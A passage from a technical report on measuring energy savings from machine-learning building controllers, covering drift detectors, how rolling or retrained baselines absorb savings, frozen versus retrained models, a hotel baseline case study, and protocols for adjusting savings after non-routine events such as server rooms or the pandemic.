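More recent figures come from district heating. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compared eight conventionally trained setups with two large pretrained models over the years 2021 to 2024. Without retraining, the eight setups' average CV(RMSE) was 4.73 percentage points worse than TabPFN-TS's in 2021 and 7.62 points worse in 2024. Retraining them after each drift-detector alarm kept the gap between 3.31 and 3.86 points. It improved the average every year, though some setups gained more than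 others.

These models forecast heat demand and were not used to calculate savings. The growing gap also depends partly on how the pretrained model's error changed. Still, almost three percentage points in three years is large relative to contracted savings of 5% or 10%. Computing time is no obstacle to retraining, since refitting the whole set of models took about three minutes.

The pretrained models adapted without retraining because each forecast uses a stretch of recent readings as input. In a savings baseline, these readings would cause the same error as using yesterday's energy use as an input. Freezing such a baseline therefore means fixing its input history as well as its weights.

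### Detecting drift

The simplest drift detector is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which plots the running total of predicted minus metered use. While the example controller saves 100 kWh a day, the line climbs by 100 kWh a day. When the gap between predicted and metered use falls to 60 kWh a day, the line becomes less steep, and the bend shows the date of the change.

Sergio Dias Consulting's *California SEM Program M&V Guide* requires this kind of chart wherever a model is used to calculate savings. SEM, or strategic energy management, is a programme that helps sites save energy mainly through better operation. Programme staff mark the dates of selected energy-saving actions on the chart and should investigate any significant change in slope.

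Software can watch for the bend automatically. One standard rule keeps a tally A of how far the daily gap g falls short of 100 kWh, after an allowance of 20 kWh for ordinary variation:

A(today) = max(0, A(yesterday) + 100 − g − 20)

An alarm goes off when A reaches 300 kWh. If the gap suddenly drops by 40 kWh, to 60 kWh, A grows by about 20 kWh a day. If the model's daily errors typically scatter by 60 kWh and are independent, the alarm takes about two weeks on average to detect this drop, and false alarms occur about once every eight months. If the same drop is spread evenly over a year, A takes about eight months to reach 300 kWh, ignoring the noise. That is roughly the average wait for a false alarm, so this rule is nearly useless against slow drift. Autocorrelated errors would make false alarms more frequent.

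With an adaptive window, the software keeps recent errors and tries splitting them at many points into an older and a newer part. When the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the building is stable and shrinks after a change.

A change in the model's average error becomes easier to detect as new data accumulate. If a year of older daily errors has a standard deviation of 60 kWh, the difference between the old and new averages has a standard error of 23 kWh after one week of new data and 11 kWh after thirty days. A 40 kWh drop would be doubtful after a week and clear after a month. But if successive daily errors have a correlation of 0.70, the standard error after thirty days is 27 kWh, and the drop is still doubtful.

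KSWIN, the detector in the district heating study, compares the whole distribution of values in two windows, so it can also detect when errors become more scattered, even if their average stays the same.

Some detectors monitor the model's inputs instead of its errors. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes a detector as a tool that checks whether the data a model now receives differ significantly from its training data. This check requires no information about savings, but an unusually hot summer can trigger it even if the building hasn't changed.

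| Method | What it can show | Extra data needed to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the cumulative gap | When the gap changed | Dates of software updates, overrides and changes to the building |
| Adaptive window on errors | That the average error has changed | Errors from days without the controller |
| Comparison of inputs with the training data | That conditions are new or a sensor is off | A second sensor or a weather station |

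Every detector based on errors has a weakness in this setting because the energy-saving measure itself looks like drift. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of how to keep models of buildings' thermal behaviour up to date, classifies both a retrofit and a change of occupancy as drift. In its data, a change in occupancy could raise or lower annual energy use, while a retrofit always cut it substantially. A model for controlling the building should adapt to the retrofit as quickly as possible, but a savings baseline should never do so.

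EVO's public-comment draft gives drift detection a smaller role, using it only to trigger inspections. It suggests tracking energy performance adjusted for operating conditions and inspecting the building when that figure shows a persistent change. The draft offers this as a cheaper alternative to regular inspections, mostly for smaller projects. EVO's *M&V Issues and Examples*, another draft from the same review, adds that the M&V plan should name who tracks each static factor, whether the owner, the contractor or a third party.

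### How a rolling baseline absorbs the savings

Engineers must decide when to retrain a model and on which data. They can retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. They can use the full history or a sliding window, which drops the oldest readings as new ones arrive. A one-year window seems a natural choice for a building because it always covers all four seasons.

In the example building, let the baseline simply be average daily use over the previous twelve months. Before the controller arrives this is 1,000 kWh. After t months, t/12 of the days in the window are controlled days at 900 kWh, so the baseline is

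1,000 − 100 × t/12

| Months after installation | Controlled days in the window | Baseline (kWh/day) | Metered use (kWh/day) | Reported savings (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 25% | 975 | 900 | 75 |
| 6 | 50% | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| 9 | 75% | 925 | 900 | 25 |
| 12 | 100% | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The controller saves 100 kWh every day, but reported savings fall to 50 kWh a day after six months and to zero after twelve. Over the first year, the building saves 36,500 kWh, but the reports include only 18,250 kWh.

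The reported total depends on the retraining schedule. If the vendor retrains quarterly instead of daily, the baseline lags behind and the reported savings for the year rise to about 22,800 kWh. If it retrains daily on the full history, starting with one year of pre-installation data, reported savings are 67 kWh a day after six months, 50 after twelve and 33 after twenty-four, and the first-year total is about 25,300 kWh. All three schedules give incorrect totals for the same controller in the same building.

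With retraining, the measured savings could shrink faster for a flexible model that includes the weather than for a plain average. To predict a mild day in April, boosted trees rely mostly on similar days in the training data. In a one-year window, these come from the past few weeks and the end of last April. If the controller has been running for two months, roughly half of the similar days are controlled, so the measured savings have already fallen by about half.

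Retraining after an alarm can be even worse. An adaptive window may need only about a month to detect that use has fallen from 1,000 to 900 kWh. It then discards the older data, and a baseline fitted to the remaining data predicts 900 kWh. The reported savings therefore fall to zero, even though the detector worked as intended.

A vendor paid a share of the savings will notice if its fee shrinks every month, but errors in its favour are easier to miss. Suppose a reinforcement-learning controller wastes 100 kWh a day during its first six months, while it is learning, and then uses 1,000 kWh a day, the same as the old controls. By then the rolling baseline has risen to 1,050 kWh a day, and it stays there for another six months. During that time the reports show savings of 50 kWh a day, although the controller saves nothing.

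A rolling baseline is useful to building managers as an alarm. Once it has settled at 900 kWh a day, if the controller stops working, metered use immediately exceeds the baseline by 100 kWh a day. That difference measures how performance has changed over the past year, not the savings.

### Four remedies

The remedies are easiest to compare in a building that has changed. A year after the controller was installed, the building would use 1,040 kWh a day without it, up from 1,000 kWh, because of new equipment. The controller still saves 100 kWh a day, so the meter shows 940 kWh.

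| Treatment of the baseline | Baseline (kWh/day) | Reported savings (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling year that includes controlled days | Moves towards 940 | Moves towards 0 |
| Frozen model | 1,000 | 60 |
| Retraining on recent days without the controller | About 1,040 | About 100 |
| Flag for controller status, with recent days without the controller | About 1,040 | About 100 |
| Flag for controller status, with no such days since installation | 1,000 | 60 |
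| New baseline from the first controlled year | 900 | −40, or 60 if the parties carry forward the original 100 |

**A frozen model** is never retrained, so it can't learn the reduced energy use as normal. Both parties can also rerun it on the same data at any time and get the same result. It becomes inaccurate when the building changes. If energy use without the controller rises by 30 kWh a day each year, reported savings fall from 100 kWh a day to 70 after one year, 40 after two and 10 after three. If use falls because staff work from home, reported savings grow instead, and the vendor has little reason to object. A frozen learned model may also depend on a sensor that somebody later moves or replaces.

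Retraining only on days without the controller keeps the savings out of the training data while letting the baseline adapt to changes in the building. There must be enough of these days, and they must be typical, since an operator who switches the controller off on busy days biases the baseline. A controller that runs all the time provides no new training days. If it is off for 36 days a year and daily errors have a standard deviation of 60 kWh, the average error over those days has a standard error of 10 kWh, or a tenth of the savings. With ten days, the standard error is 19 kWh.

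Old data can also outweigh the new in retraining. If the modeller adds 36 recent days at 1,040 kWh to 365 older days at 1,000 kWh, the average rises by only 3.6 kWh, less than a tenth of the actual change. The modeller can drop the old data, give them less weight, or add a term for a shift in level. But 36 days don't cover a full year of weather, so it may be best to estimate the effect of temperature from the old data and the level from the new.

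**A flag for controller status** lets the modeller train on every day. In its simplest form the model is

E = a + bT − s × z

where z is 1 when the controller is on and 0 when it is off. The coefficient s is then the savings, and setting z to 0 gives the baseline. A fuller version would let the savings vary with temperature.

The flag z helps only if days with and without the controller overlap in time. If every day without the controller comes before the installation and every day with it comes after, z only separates the period before from the period after. The model then attributes any other change between the two periods to the controller, and in this building it would estimate the savings at 60 kWh.

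If the date is also an input, a tree model may use it instead of the flag to separate the two periods. Setting z to 0 then changes nothing, and the estimated savings are zero. The flag can also be wrong. *From Data to Valves* describes tests before live use in which 78 of 104 units reported that the controller was active while the software was withholding its commands. A model trained on such records would treat conventional days as controlled ones and underestimate the savings.

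**An agreed new baseline** replaces the old one from a stated date. This is sensible after a major change to the building, when the parties no longer trust the old model. But if the new baseline comes from a year with the controller running, later reports show only what has changed since that year. The parties then carry forward the original saving of 100 kWh without measuring it. If the controller was saving only 60 kWh by then, they overstate the savings for as long as the agreement lasts. Under EVO's draft, reports that assume future savings based on past ones don't adhere to IPMVP. The date also matters, because a vendor benefits from starting the new baseline after a year of unusually high use.

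For payments, the safest arrangement is probably a frozen model plus a second one that the team refits using data from randomly chosen days without the controller. As long as the two models' predictions differ by no more than an agreed amount, the parties use the frozen model to calculate the fee. If the difference is larger, they look for the cause and apply any new baseline only to later reports. Running the example building without the controller for 36 days a year gives up 3,600 kWh of savings, about a tenth of the total.

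### What the rulebooks say about updating a baseline

When an evaluation using calibrated simulation lasts several years, EVO's draft requires the team either to recalibrate the model every year of the reporting period or to use the simulation for the first year only. In the second case, the team then switches to whole-facility metering, with the first year of steady operation as the new baseline, to track whether the savings persist in later years.

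Yearly recalibration of a simulation does not lose the savings as a rolling baseline does, because the measure is a separate part of the model that the engineer can remove. The engineer adjusts the simulation to match the building with the measure in place, then removes the measure, such as a more efficient chiller or a different schedule, and runs the simulation again. Boosted trees trained on controlled days have no such part to remove, unless the modeller has included a status flag and the trees have used it. The rule for simulations therefore does not support a vendor's retraining of a learned baseline on every day's data.

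Neither the draft nor EVO's published answers set a rule for retraining learned baselines. Asked by a reader about machine learning, EVO explained that its fit statistics assume ordinary least squares and apply to the training data. It encouraged modellers to use more advanced checks as well, but wrote that IPMVP "currently has no recommendations" on how to run out-of-sample tests or what counts as a pass. Guidance was still being prepared.

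Under the draft's general principles, reporting should be consistent across different periods of the same project, which is hard to reconcile with a model that changes every night. A rolling baseline year also breaks the draft's rule that the baseline period ends before the owner commits to the project.

The scope of Guideline 14 that ASHRAE approved in an October 2025 addendum refers to "measured preretrofit and postretrofit billing data". A rolling training window blurs the division between the two periods. Neither the addendum nor the 2024 corrections added a rule on retraining, so the parties to a contract that cites either protocol have to decide how to handle it.

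California's SEM guide shows what such rules can look like, although it covers only linear regressions. The baseline period is 12 or 24 consecutive months, and as Sergio Dias Consulting sets out, it may not end more than three months before or after the start of the reporting period it serves. The guide recommends a check at least every quarter, with questions such as these:

- Have operating characteristics changed dramatically?
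- Has production or another variable moved outside its baseline range?
- Has the site installed or removed any major energy use?
- Do the savings fail to match what the site's recorded actions should have saved?

A "yes" answer leads to a review of the model. If the model is no longer valid, the site must stop using it and try to repair it before using other methods. The guide warns against "hunting" for a model that passes.

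The question about recorded actions is the most useful one for a learning controller, because answering it means comparing the model with outside evidence. The guide's statistical tests are less useful because R², CV(RMSE) and net bias on the baseline data never change for a frozen model. A model that passed in its first year will keep passing, however badly it now fits the building.

The guide also describes how to count savings year by year without refitting the model. If savings against the original baseline total 36,500 kWh in the first year and 40,000 kWh in the second, the programme credits 3,500 kWh of new savings in the second year. When a site does get a new baseline, the new model already includes the earlier savings, so the programme doesn't subtract them again. This works for the programme because it has already credited those savings, but a vendor on a ten-year contract for a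 share of the savings hasn't yet been paid for them.

### A hotel baseline that failed its own test

*From Data to Valves*, published in November 2026, shows these problems in a system with an embedded baseline. One small computer in each building runs three learning components: a temperature forecaster that updates itself every five minutes, a reinforcement-learning cooling-valve controller that can learn every night, and the baseline. The developers retrain the baseline once a quarter, again using only conventionally controlled days, and it takes no signals from the other two components.

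This separation is deliberate and sound. The forecaster stayed accurate over eighteen months because it adapts to changes in the building, but a baseline that learned the same way would adapt to the controller's savings too. The developers also do not let test-period results trigger retraining, so nobody can keep refitting the model until a test comes out well.

The baseline was tested at a 545-room hotel with a daily meter for cooling energy. Before a model was accepted, it was checked on a block of 43 days.

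| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | At least 0.85 | 0.859 |
| CV(RMSE) | At most 15% | 14.12% |
| Net bias (NMBE) | Within ±5% | +7.85% |
| Overlap between inputs (variance inflation factor) | Below 10 | 2.71 |

The model failed on bias. The developers attribute this to a shift in the hotel's energy use, which in December 2025 was 26% higher than a year earlier for the same peak enthalpy, a measure of the heat and moisture in the air. They don't say what caused the shift. Since the hotel was using more energy than before, the positive sign of the bias presumably means that the model predicted too little. If so, a controller that saved 5% in those weeks would have appeared to increase energy use by about 3%.

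The developers deployed the model even though it had failed one of the limits that, by their own description, decide whether a model is packaged for use. They report that "the linear model is deployed" because it is easy to interpret and needs no extra software, but they don't explain why they set the failed limit aside. There is a reasonable case for deploying it, since the excess bias had a known date and the more complex tree models had ranked lower overall. But customers get little protection from a limit that the developer can set aside without giving a reason.

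Later results look much better. Over a separate 46-day period under conventional control, the model's predicted total differed from the metered total by 0.07%. No controller was saving energy on those days, so the whole difference was model error.

The 0.07% error is a real result for one 46-day period, but it was partly luck and is a poor guide to the error in the next period. The developers' own planning assumes a daily error of 8.6% and a correlation of 0.70 between successive days. With those values, a 46-day total would typically be off by about 3%. On another held-out period, the total was off by 6.05% before retraining.

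Retraining on a longer history of 607 conventional days cut that 6.05% error to 1.38% on the same held-out data. CV(RMSE) fell from 8.56% to 6.49%. These figures also show what kind of improvement it was. The square of CV(RMSE) is the square of the error in the total plus the square of the scatter around it:

- Before retraining: 8.56² ≈ 6.05² + 6.1²
- After retraining: 6.49² ≈ 1.38² + 6.3²

Retraining corrected the model's overall level but hardly changed the scatter, so it did almost nothing to improve its predictions of day-to-day differences. This is the right correction for conventional days. But a controller that saves 6% also shifts the level by 6%, so the same retraining on controlled days would have removed most of the estimated savings.

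The split between constant offset and random scatter also affects the developers' plans for a trial of the controller. They estimate that about four months would be enough to detect a 5% saving, but this treats all of the 8.6% daily error as random scatter. About half of the squared error came from a constant offset of about 6%, which would hide a 5% saving however long the trial lasted. The developers plan to compare alternate days with and without the controller, which would largely avoid this problem because the offset affects both kinds of day equally.

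None of this has yet produced certified savings. The controller has run only in shadow mode, where it calculates valve settings but does not apply them. Its live shadow trial is at a different hotel from the one used for the baseline, and the energy data there were waiting for a meter repair. The paper confusingly calls the 46 days "post-AI" and the training days "non-AI" without explaining what AI control the first hotel had used.

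The developers acknowledge that the baseline covers one site and less than two full years. That is too short a period to tell whether December 2025 was a lasting change or an unusual winter, so it is unclear whether retraining on it was a correction or a mistake. The developers list an adaptive-window drift detector as future work.

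## Non-routine events and adjustments

*From Data to Valves* retrained its baseline after an unexplained jump in the hotel's energy use. The M&V protocols would instead treat the jump as a possible non-routine event. Someone would have to find its cause before adjusting the savings in a separate calculation that both parties can check.

### What counts as an event

A non-routine event abruptly changes Y₀, the energy the building would have used without the measure, but does not change the baseline model's prediction P.

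| Kind of change | Example | Prediction P | Use without the measure, Y₀ | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine variation | A hot week | Rises | Rises | None, the model covers it |
| Non-routine event | A new server room | Unchanged | Jumps on a known date | Adjustment |
| Drift | A few more screens every month | Unchanged | Creeps upwards | Review of the model |
| Effect of the measure | The controller slows the fans | Unchanged | Unchanged | None, this is the saving |

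The purpose of an adjustment is therefore to bring P back into line with Y₀.

Whether a change is a non-routine event also depends on the model's inputs. If half the staff leave an office, this is a non-routine event for a baseline that uses only weather data, but routine variation for one that also uses badge counts.

*IPMVP's Snapshot on Advanced Measurement & Verification* (Webster, 2020) allows adjustments only for events unrelated to the project. This condition is easy to apply to new insulation, which stays the same after installation, but much harder to apply to a controller that changes the building's operation every few minutes.

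The most detailed binding rules are probably those for energy savings certificates in New South Wales, set out in the NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *PIAM&V method application requirements for non-routine events and adjustments* (2026). They treat savings from other certified projects inside the measurement boundary as non-routine events. If a lighting upgrade in the same building has already earned certificates, the provider adds the upgrade's savings back to the metered use. Otherwise both projects would get credit for the same kilowatt-hours.

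### EVO's procedure

Webster (2020), in *IPMVP Application Guide on Non-Routine Events & Adjustments*, sets out EVO's approach to events, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Plan.** The M&V plan lists the static factors, how the team will track them, how large a change must be before anyone acts, and what the savings reports must disclose about adjustments.
2. **Detect.** The team watches the static factors and the site's own monitoring data. It also looks in the meter data for new patterns, outliers, bends in a cumulative savings chart and unusual model errors. Savings that are much higher or lower than expected are another reason to look.
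3. **Judge.** The team finds the root cause and makes a rough estimate of the effect on savings.
4. **Quantify.** The guide has ten methods, including submeters, small additional models and engineering calculations.
5. **Check the uncertainty.** The team estimates the error in the adjustment, combines it with the error in the savings, and decides whether to apply the adjustment at all.
6. **Document.** The report shows the adjustment in the form the parties agreed in the plan.

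If no adjustment works, the team can backcast, which means fitting a model to the reporting period and using it to predict the baseline period. It can use "chaining", which links the two periods through a model of a period in between. It can also switch to another IPMVP option, or redefine or cancel the project.

The check in step 5 matters because a bad adjustment can do as much damage as a missing one, as EVO notes in its summary of the guide. Not every change requires an adjustment. Phillips (2018), in *M&V Focus Issue #2*, gives a colleague's new desk fan as an example of a change to ignore, and a rise in the number of occupants over four months as one to adjust for.

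The New South Wales rules are stricter about causes. The certificate provider can make an adjustment only if it identifies both a root cause and a specific cause, so it could not have adjusted for the hotel's unexplained December. It must also keep evidence such as invoices, internal memos, dated photographs or logs from the building management system.

EVO's October 2020 guide was written for regression-based energy models and has no separate procedure for a baseline that retrains itself. Most of its steps still apply to a learned baseline, as long as the analyst freezes the model before looking for non-routine events.

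### A server room in July

Suppose an office has an adjusted baseline of 1,500,000 kWh for the year and a new controller saves 10% of it, or 150,000 kWh. Halfway through the year, a tenant opens a server room that draws a steady 20 kW. Over the remaining 4,380 hours, the servers use 87,600 kWh. The cooling plant also has to remove their heat. If it uses 1 kWh of electricity for every 4 kWh of heat it removes, this adds 21,900 kWh.

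| Treatment | Metered use (kWh) | Adjustment (kWh) | Reported savings (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without the servers | 1,350,000 | 0 | 150,000 (10.0%) |
| Servers, no adjustment | 1,459,500 | 0 | 40,500 (2.7%) |
| Adjustment for the servers alone | 1,459,500 | 87,600 | 128,100 (8.5%) |
| Adjustment for the servers and their cooling | 1,459,500 | 109,500 | 150,000 (10.0%) |

Without an adjustment, a vendor paid by results loses 73% of its fee because a tenant bought servers. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how the parties measure the servers' effect.

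| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering calculation | Rated power, hours of use, cooling efficiency | Depends on assumptions |
| Submetering | A meter on the new load | Misses effects elsewhere in the building |
| Indicator variable | Readings from before and after, and the date | Includes anything else that changed at that time |
| Excluding data | Enough other days in similar weather | Assumes the excluded days would have been like the rest |
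| Comparison group | Similar buildings without the measure | Corrects only for events that the whole group shares |

An engineering calculation is inexpensive, but errors often come from the nameplate rating. Suppose the servers are rated at 20 kW but draw only 12 kW. With cooling, they add 65,700 kWh, but an engineer who relies on the nameplate adjusts by 109,500 kWh. The report then shows savings of 193,800 kWh, which is 29% too high. In a worked answer about new fans, EVO suggests nameplate calculations only for small constant loads. It recommends short-term logging for larger constant loads and a permanent submeter for variable ones.

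Learned baselines also need non-routine adjustments. The savings of 604,527 kWh at the Limerick factory included one because the site's floor area had grown by 20% and needed more cooling. Gallagher and colleagues scaled the adjustment by floor area, which assumes that the new space needs as much cooling per square metre as the old. Their margin of error came from the baseline model, so it excluded any error in that assumption.

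A submeter on the server room accurately measures the 87,600 kWh used there but not the 21,900 kWh used at the central cooling plant, which the engineer still has to estimate. In New South Wales, a submeter's clock must agree with the main meter's to within 5% of the reading interval, which is three minutes for hourly data. The provider must also discard any interval with more than 2% of its data missing.

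An indicator variable works like the flag for controller status, except that it is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The coefficient is the event's average effect, here 600 kWh a day. Suppose the model's daily errors are typically 320 kWh, with a correlation of 0.70 between successive days. Each half of the year then contains about 32 independent days' worth of information, so the standard error of the coefficient is at least

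320 × √(1/32 + 1/32) = 80 kWh a day

Over the half-year that is 14,600 kWh, or about 10% of the savings.

Ignoring an event causes an error equal to its full effect, while adjusting for it from the meter data typically leaves an error of 80 kWh a day. The adjustment therefore improves the estimate only if the event changes use by more than that, equivalent to a constant load of about 3.3 kW. The desk fan uses far less. A smaller load can still deserve an adjustment if it has a submeter, since the error is then much smaller.

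A single coefficient also treats the effect as constant, but some effects vary with the weather. SBW Consulting's *Potential Analytics for Non-Routine Adjustments* (2018) gives the example of a server room, where removing the same heat takes more electricity on a hot day. For such events, the firm suggests fitting short models to the periods just before and just after, but warns that both may have too little data. A permanent change during installation is even harder to adjust for because it coincides with the measure. SBW Consulting expects engineers to calculate those effects by hand. A learning controller that takes months to install and tune lengthens the period in which such changes can occur.

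Excluding data suits short events. New South Wales caps the exclusion at 25% of a measurement period, and SBW Consulting attributes the same limit to Guideline 14. Six months of server load far exceeds that limit. Without a submeter, the certificate provider would have to fit a model to only the six months before the servers arrived and compare it with a baseline from a similar season. If the controller saves mostly on cooling and those six months were winter and spring, the result would be weak evidence of summer savings. The rules also forbid excluding times when the measure is expected to increase energy use, so a provider cannot drop the controller's worst weeks by calling them events.

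A comparison group is useful for changes that affect many buildings at once. It would not help with the servers, because the other buildings didn't get any. The evaluator subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the buildings with the measure, a calculation called difference-in-differences. NEEP's 2020 webinar on M&V protocols lists it among evaluators' tools for programmes whose original savings claims had no comparison group. Granderson's *Advanced M&V Field Results and Research* describes a utility analysis that fitted hourly 2015 baselines to customers inside and outside its efficiency programmes and compared both with 2018. The participants' savings ranged from about 7% to 17% over the day, and the non-participants' results helped show which hours stood out from the noise.

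### Detecting events automatically

Site staff are the best source of information about non-routine events, but they may forget to report them. Software can flag possible events to ask them about. SBW Consulting created artificial data for a building that stayed open two hours later every day in May. The later closing added at least 20 kW in each of the 62 extra hours, against random variation of about 15 kW. The change was hard to see when plotted against temperature, but SBW Consulting found it easier to see on a heat map of the model's errors, with hours on the horizontal axis and dates on the vertical axis.

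The fullest published test of automatic detection is by Touzani, Ravache and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Change Detection of Building Energy Consumption*. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a boosted-tree baseline to the year before the measure.
2. Predict hourly use for the year after it.
3. For each day, calculate a score for how different the predicted and metered profiles are. The score combines the distance between the two curves with a measure of whether they rise and fall together.
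4. Search the series of daily scores for change points, dates on which their average or spread shifts.

For step 4, the software divides the year into segments and minimises

Σ C(segment) + βn

C is small when the scores within a segment are similar, n is the number of change points, and β is the penalty for each change point. Without the penalty, the software could keep improving the fit by splitting the year into smaller and smaller segments.

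The researchers tested this on eight simulated buildings, four primary schools and four large offices, in Miami, Chicago, San Francisco and Phoenix. Each had an efficiency measure, two holidays that the baseline didn't account for, and at least one larger event such as a cooling failure or a jump in plug loads. This gave 31 dates to find, counting the start and end of temporary events separately. A flag within two days of the true date counted as a hit. The table gives the total results for all eight buildings.

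| What the change-point search examined | Dates found, out of 31 | Flags raised | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily energy use alone | 8 | 88 | 80 |
| Distance from the baseline's prediction | 21 | 52 | 31 |
| Distance and shape together | 28 | 51 | 23 |

The best method found 90% of the dates of non-routine events, but 45% of its flags were false. That is about three false flags per building per year, which is tolerable if each one requires only a phone call but would be a serious problem if each one automatically changed the calculated savings. Requiring flags to fall within one day of the event reduced the number of correct detections to 22.

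The efficiency measure itself caused some false flags. A more efficient chiller saves energy only when the building needs cooling, so the gap between predicted and metered energy use changes with the seasons, and the software can wrongly flag this as an event. A learning controller whose savings also change as it learns would probably cause more false flags. The search also assumes that daily scores within a segment are independent. Real buildings tend to have runs of similar errors, which can look like short events.

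Touzani and colleagues then estimated the savings with and without adjustments. The unadjusted estimates were off by 1.0 to 11.9 percentage points. After adjustment, no error exceeded 0.7 points. In the Phoenix office, for example, true savings were 5.1%, but a jump in plug loads lowered the unadjusted estimate to −3.8%. The adjusted estimate was 5.8%.

This is a best case, as the researchers acknowledge, because they used the exact dates of every event, which a person would normally have to confirm. They also tuned the method extensively and reported their best results, apparently on the same eight buildings. None of the data came from a real building. They insist on keeping a "human in the loop", partly because software can't tell whether an unexpected summer term at a school is an event or how that school always operates.

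*Detecting the undetected*, later work from Berkeley Lab, examines how often non-routine events occur and how large they should be before anyone acts on them. It still treats separating events from ordinary noise as a fundamental open question. The title of *A hybrid statistical-engineering approach to enhance the performance of non-routine event detection* (June 2026) suggests that the field is moving towards combining statistics with knowledge of the building.

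According to Granderson's slides, the field has collective experience of non-routine events but no comprehensive data on how often they occur or how much effect they have. The slides include a puzzling group of projects from a Connecticut pilot, whose results ranged from −184% to +253% against forecasts. Non-routine events are only one possible explanation for this range.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was a non-routine event in nearly every commercial building at once. EVO released its guide during the pandemic, which its chairman called "one of the most far-reaching non-routine events of recent times". Lockdown dates were public, so detecting the event took no algorithm, but its effect was hard to work out. SEM Hub's *Impacts of COVID-19 on M&V of Energy Savings* describes reported savings that included "COVID savings or COVID penalties".

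Suppose an office normally uses 1,000 kWh a day without its new controller and 900 kWh with it. During a lockdown, it would use 700 kWh without the controller, and the meter shows 630 kWh with it. A weather-only baseline still predicts 1,000 kWh, so the unadjusted report shows savings of 370 kWh a day.

Two corrections are defensible, and they can give different savings. Lowering the baseline to 700 kWh gives savings of 70 kWh, the energy the controller actually avoided. Touzani and colleagues' method instead replaces the metered readings with a prediction of what the controlled building would have used without the event. This gives 1,000 − 900 = 100 kWh, the savings the controller would have made in normal conditions. The two methods give different results for a half-empty building, where a vendor will naturally prefer 100 kWh, but not for the server room, because there the controller saves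 the same amount with or without the event. SBW Consulting notes that the treatment of a temporary event depends on how the programme defines savings, so the contract should settle this before an event occurs.

A comparison group can estimate the 70 kWh. If similar offices without the controller used 30% less than their baselines predicted and this one used 37% less, the difference is 7% of 1,000 kWh. But it is difficult to establish that the offices responded to the lockdown in similar ways. If this building's use would have dropped by only 25% without the controller because a laboratory stayed open, the true saving is 12%, and the comparison underestimates it by almost half.

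New South Wales asks for evidence that the pandemic changed energy use at a particular site before accepting it as a reason for an adjustment. The July 2026 revision of its rules still covers COVID-19. For an office, the evidence could be attendance records, people counters or the number of devices on the local network. A project could also avoid the affected months. In one of the department's examples, a measure installed on 20 January 2020 has a reporting period of 55 days, ending on 15 March, which the provider compares with the same weeks a year earlier. This avoids the pandemic's effects but leaves less than two months of summer and early autumn to represent the year.

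A learned baseline with badge counts as an input may still be wrong for a lockdown, because an ordinary year has few empty weekdays. The model would have learned about empty buildings mainly from Sundays, when the ventilation was probably off. If the ventilation kept to its weekday schedule during the lockdown, the model would predict too little energy use and understate the savings.

### What changes when the baseline learns

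An embedded baseline can absorb an event without leaving a record. Suppose the office with the server room refits its baseline every quarter, using days when the controller is off. After enough such days, the prediction rises by 600 kWh a day. This may well be the right amount, but nobody has identified the servers as the cause, estimated their use or agreed to the change. A faulty sensor could also have caused part of the rise without anyone knowing.

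As a safeguard, the team can run the old and new models on the same fixed set of days after every refit. If their predicted energy totals differ by more than the plan's threshold for non-routine events, the team opens an event record and looks for a cause before using the new model.

Extra sensors can turn some static factors into routine inputs. Metering servers, counting occupants and recording opening hours leaves fewer unexpected changes to adjust for, which is an advantage of learned baselines. But a model can learn the effect of an input only if that input varied during the baseline period. If the server room used no power all year, neither a regression nor a boosted-tree model can learn how 20 kW of servers will affect the building's energy use. An engineer can still use the sensor as a submeter and subtract its readings directly.

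A sensor installed with the controller has no data from the baseline period. New South Wales lets a provider use its adjustment methods only if the baseline and reporting-period models have identical independent variables. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the two-model method that Solonen and colleagues prefer for district heating, in which only the reporting-period model includes indoor temperature.

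Learning by the controller can also bias the adjustment. Suppose the servers add 600 kWh a day in the same month that the controller's learning cuts use by 100 kWh a day. The coefficient on an indicator variable for the servers' arrival is then 500 kWh, so the adjustment is too small and the vendor gets no credit for the improvement. If the controller gets worse by 100 kWh a day instead, the coefficient rises to 700 kWh and the adjustment hides the deterioration. A submeter avoids both errors because it measures the servers' use directly.

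The greatest risk comes from software that both finds events and calculates the adjustments, especially if its owner benefits from high savings. Phillips, who chaired EVO's IPMVP committee, warned of "adjustment abuse" well before such software was common. The person who does the M&V often also implements the project, and an adjustment can turn a higher utility bill into a saving, sometimes justifiably.

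Estimated total savings can be wrong even when every adjustment is accurate, if some events are left unadjusted. In Touzani and colleagues' eight buildings, true savings averaged 9.2% and the fully adjusted estimates averaged 9.0%. Non-routine events had made savings look too low in five buildings and too high in three. If a vendor adjusted only the five, the average estimate would be 11.1%, overstating savings by about a fifth, and an auditor who checked each of those adjustments would find nothing wrong.

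Non-routine adjustments can inflate reported savings even when no non-routine event has occurred. Suppose a controller saves 5% of baseline energy, and monthly estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Software flags an event whenever a month's estimate falls more than 4 points below 5%, and resets that month to 5%. It leaves all other months unchanged, including those with unusually high estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, the average reported savings rise to about 6%.

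Requiring a documented cause for each adjustment is a limited safeguard, because something has usually changed in a large building in any given month, and people look harder for a change when savings are lower than expected. The New South Wales rule, which allows no adjustment without a cause, is also conservative in only one direction. The vendor gets no credit when energy use rises for unknown reasons, but keeps the benefit when use falls for unknown reasons.

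A better arrangement is to apply the same threshold to rises and falls in energy use, fix the detector's settings before the reporting period, and log every flag, including dismissed ones. Reports can show savings before and after adjustment. If nearly every adjustment raises savings, the customer has a good reason to ask for an outside review. Testing the controller on randomly chosen days reduces the need for adjustments, because most events affect days with and without the controller similarly.

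### Deciding the hard cases

SBW Consulting lists heating and cooling setpoints and control strategies among the static factors whose change can be a non-routine event, and New South Wales gives setpoint changes as an example of a cause of such events. EVO's public-comment draft also includes setpoints among a building's static conditions. But a learning controller works by changing setpoints, so a vendor or customer who read these lists literally could call almost anything the controller does a non-routine event.

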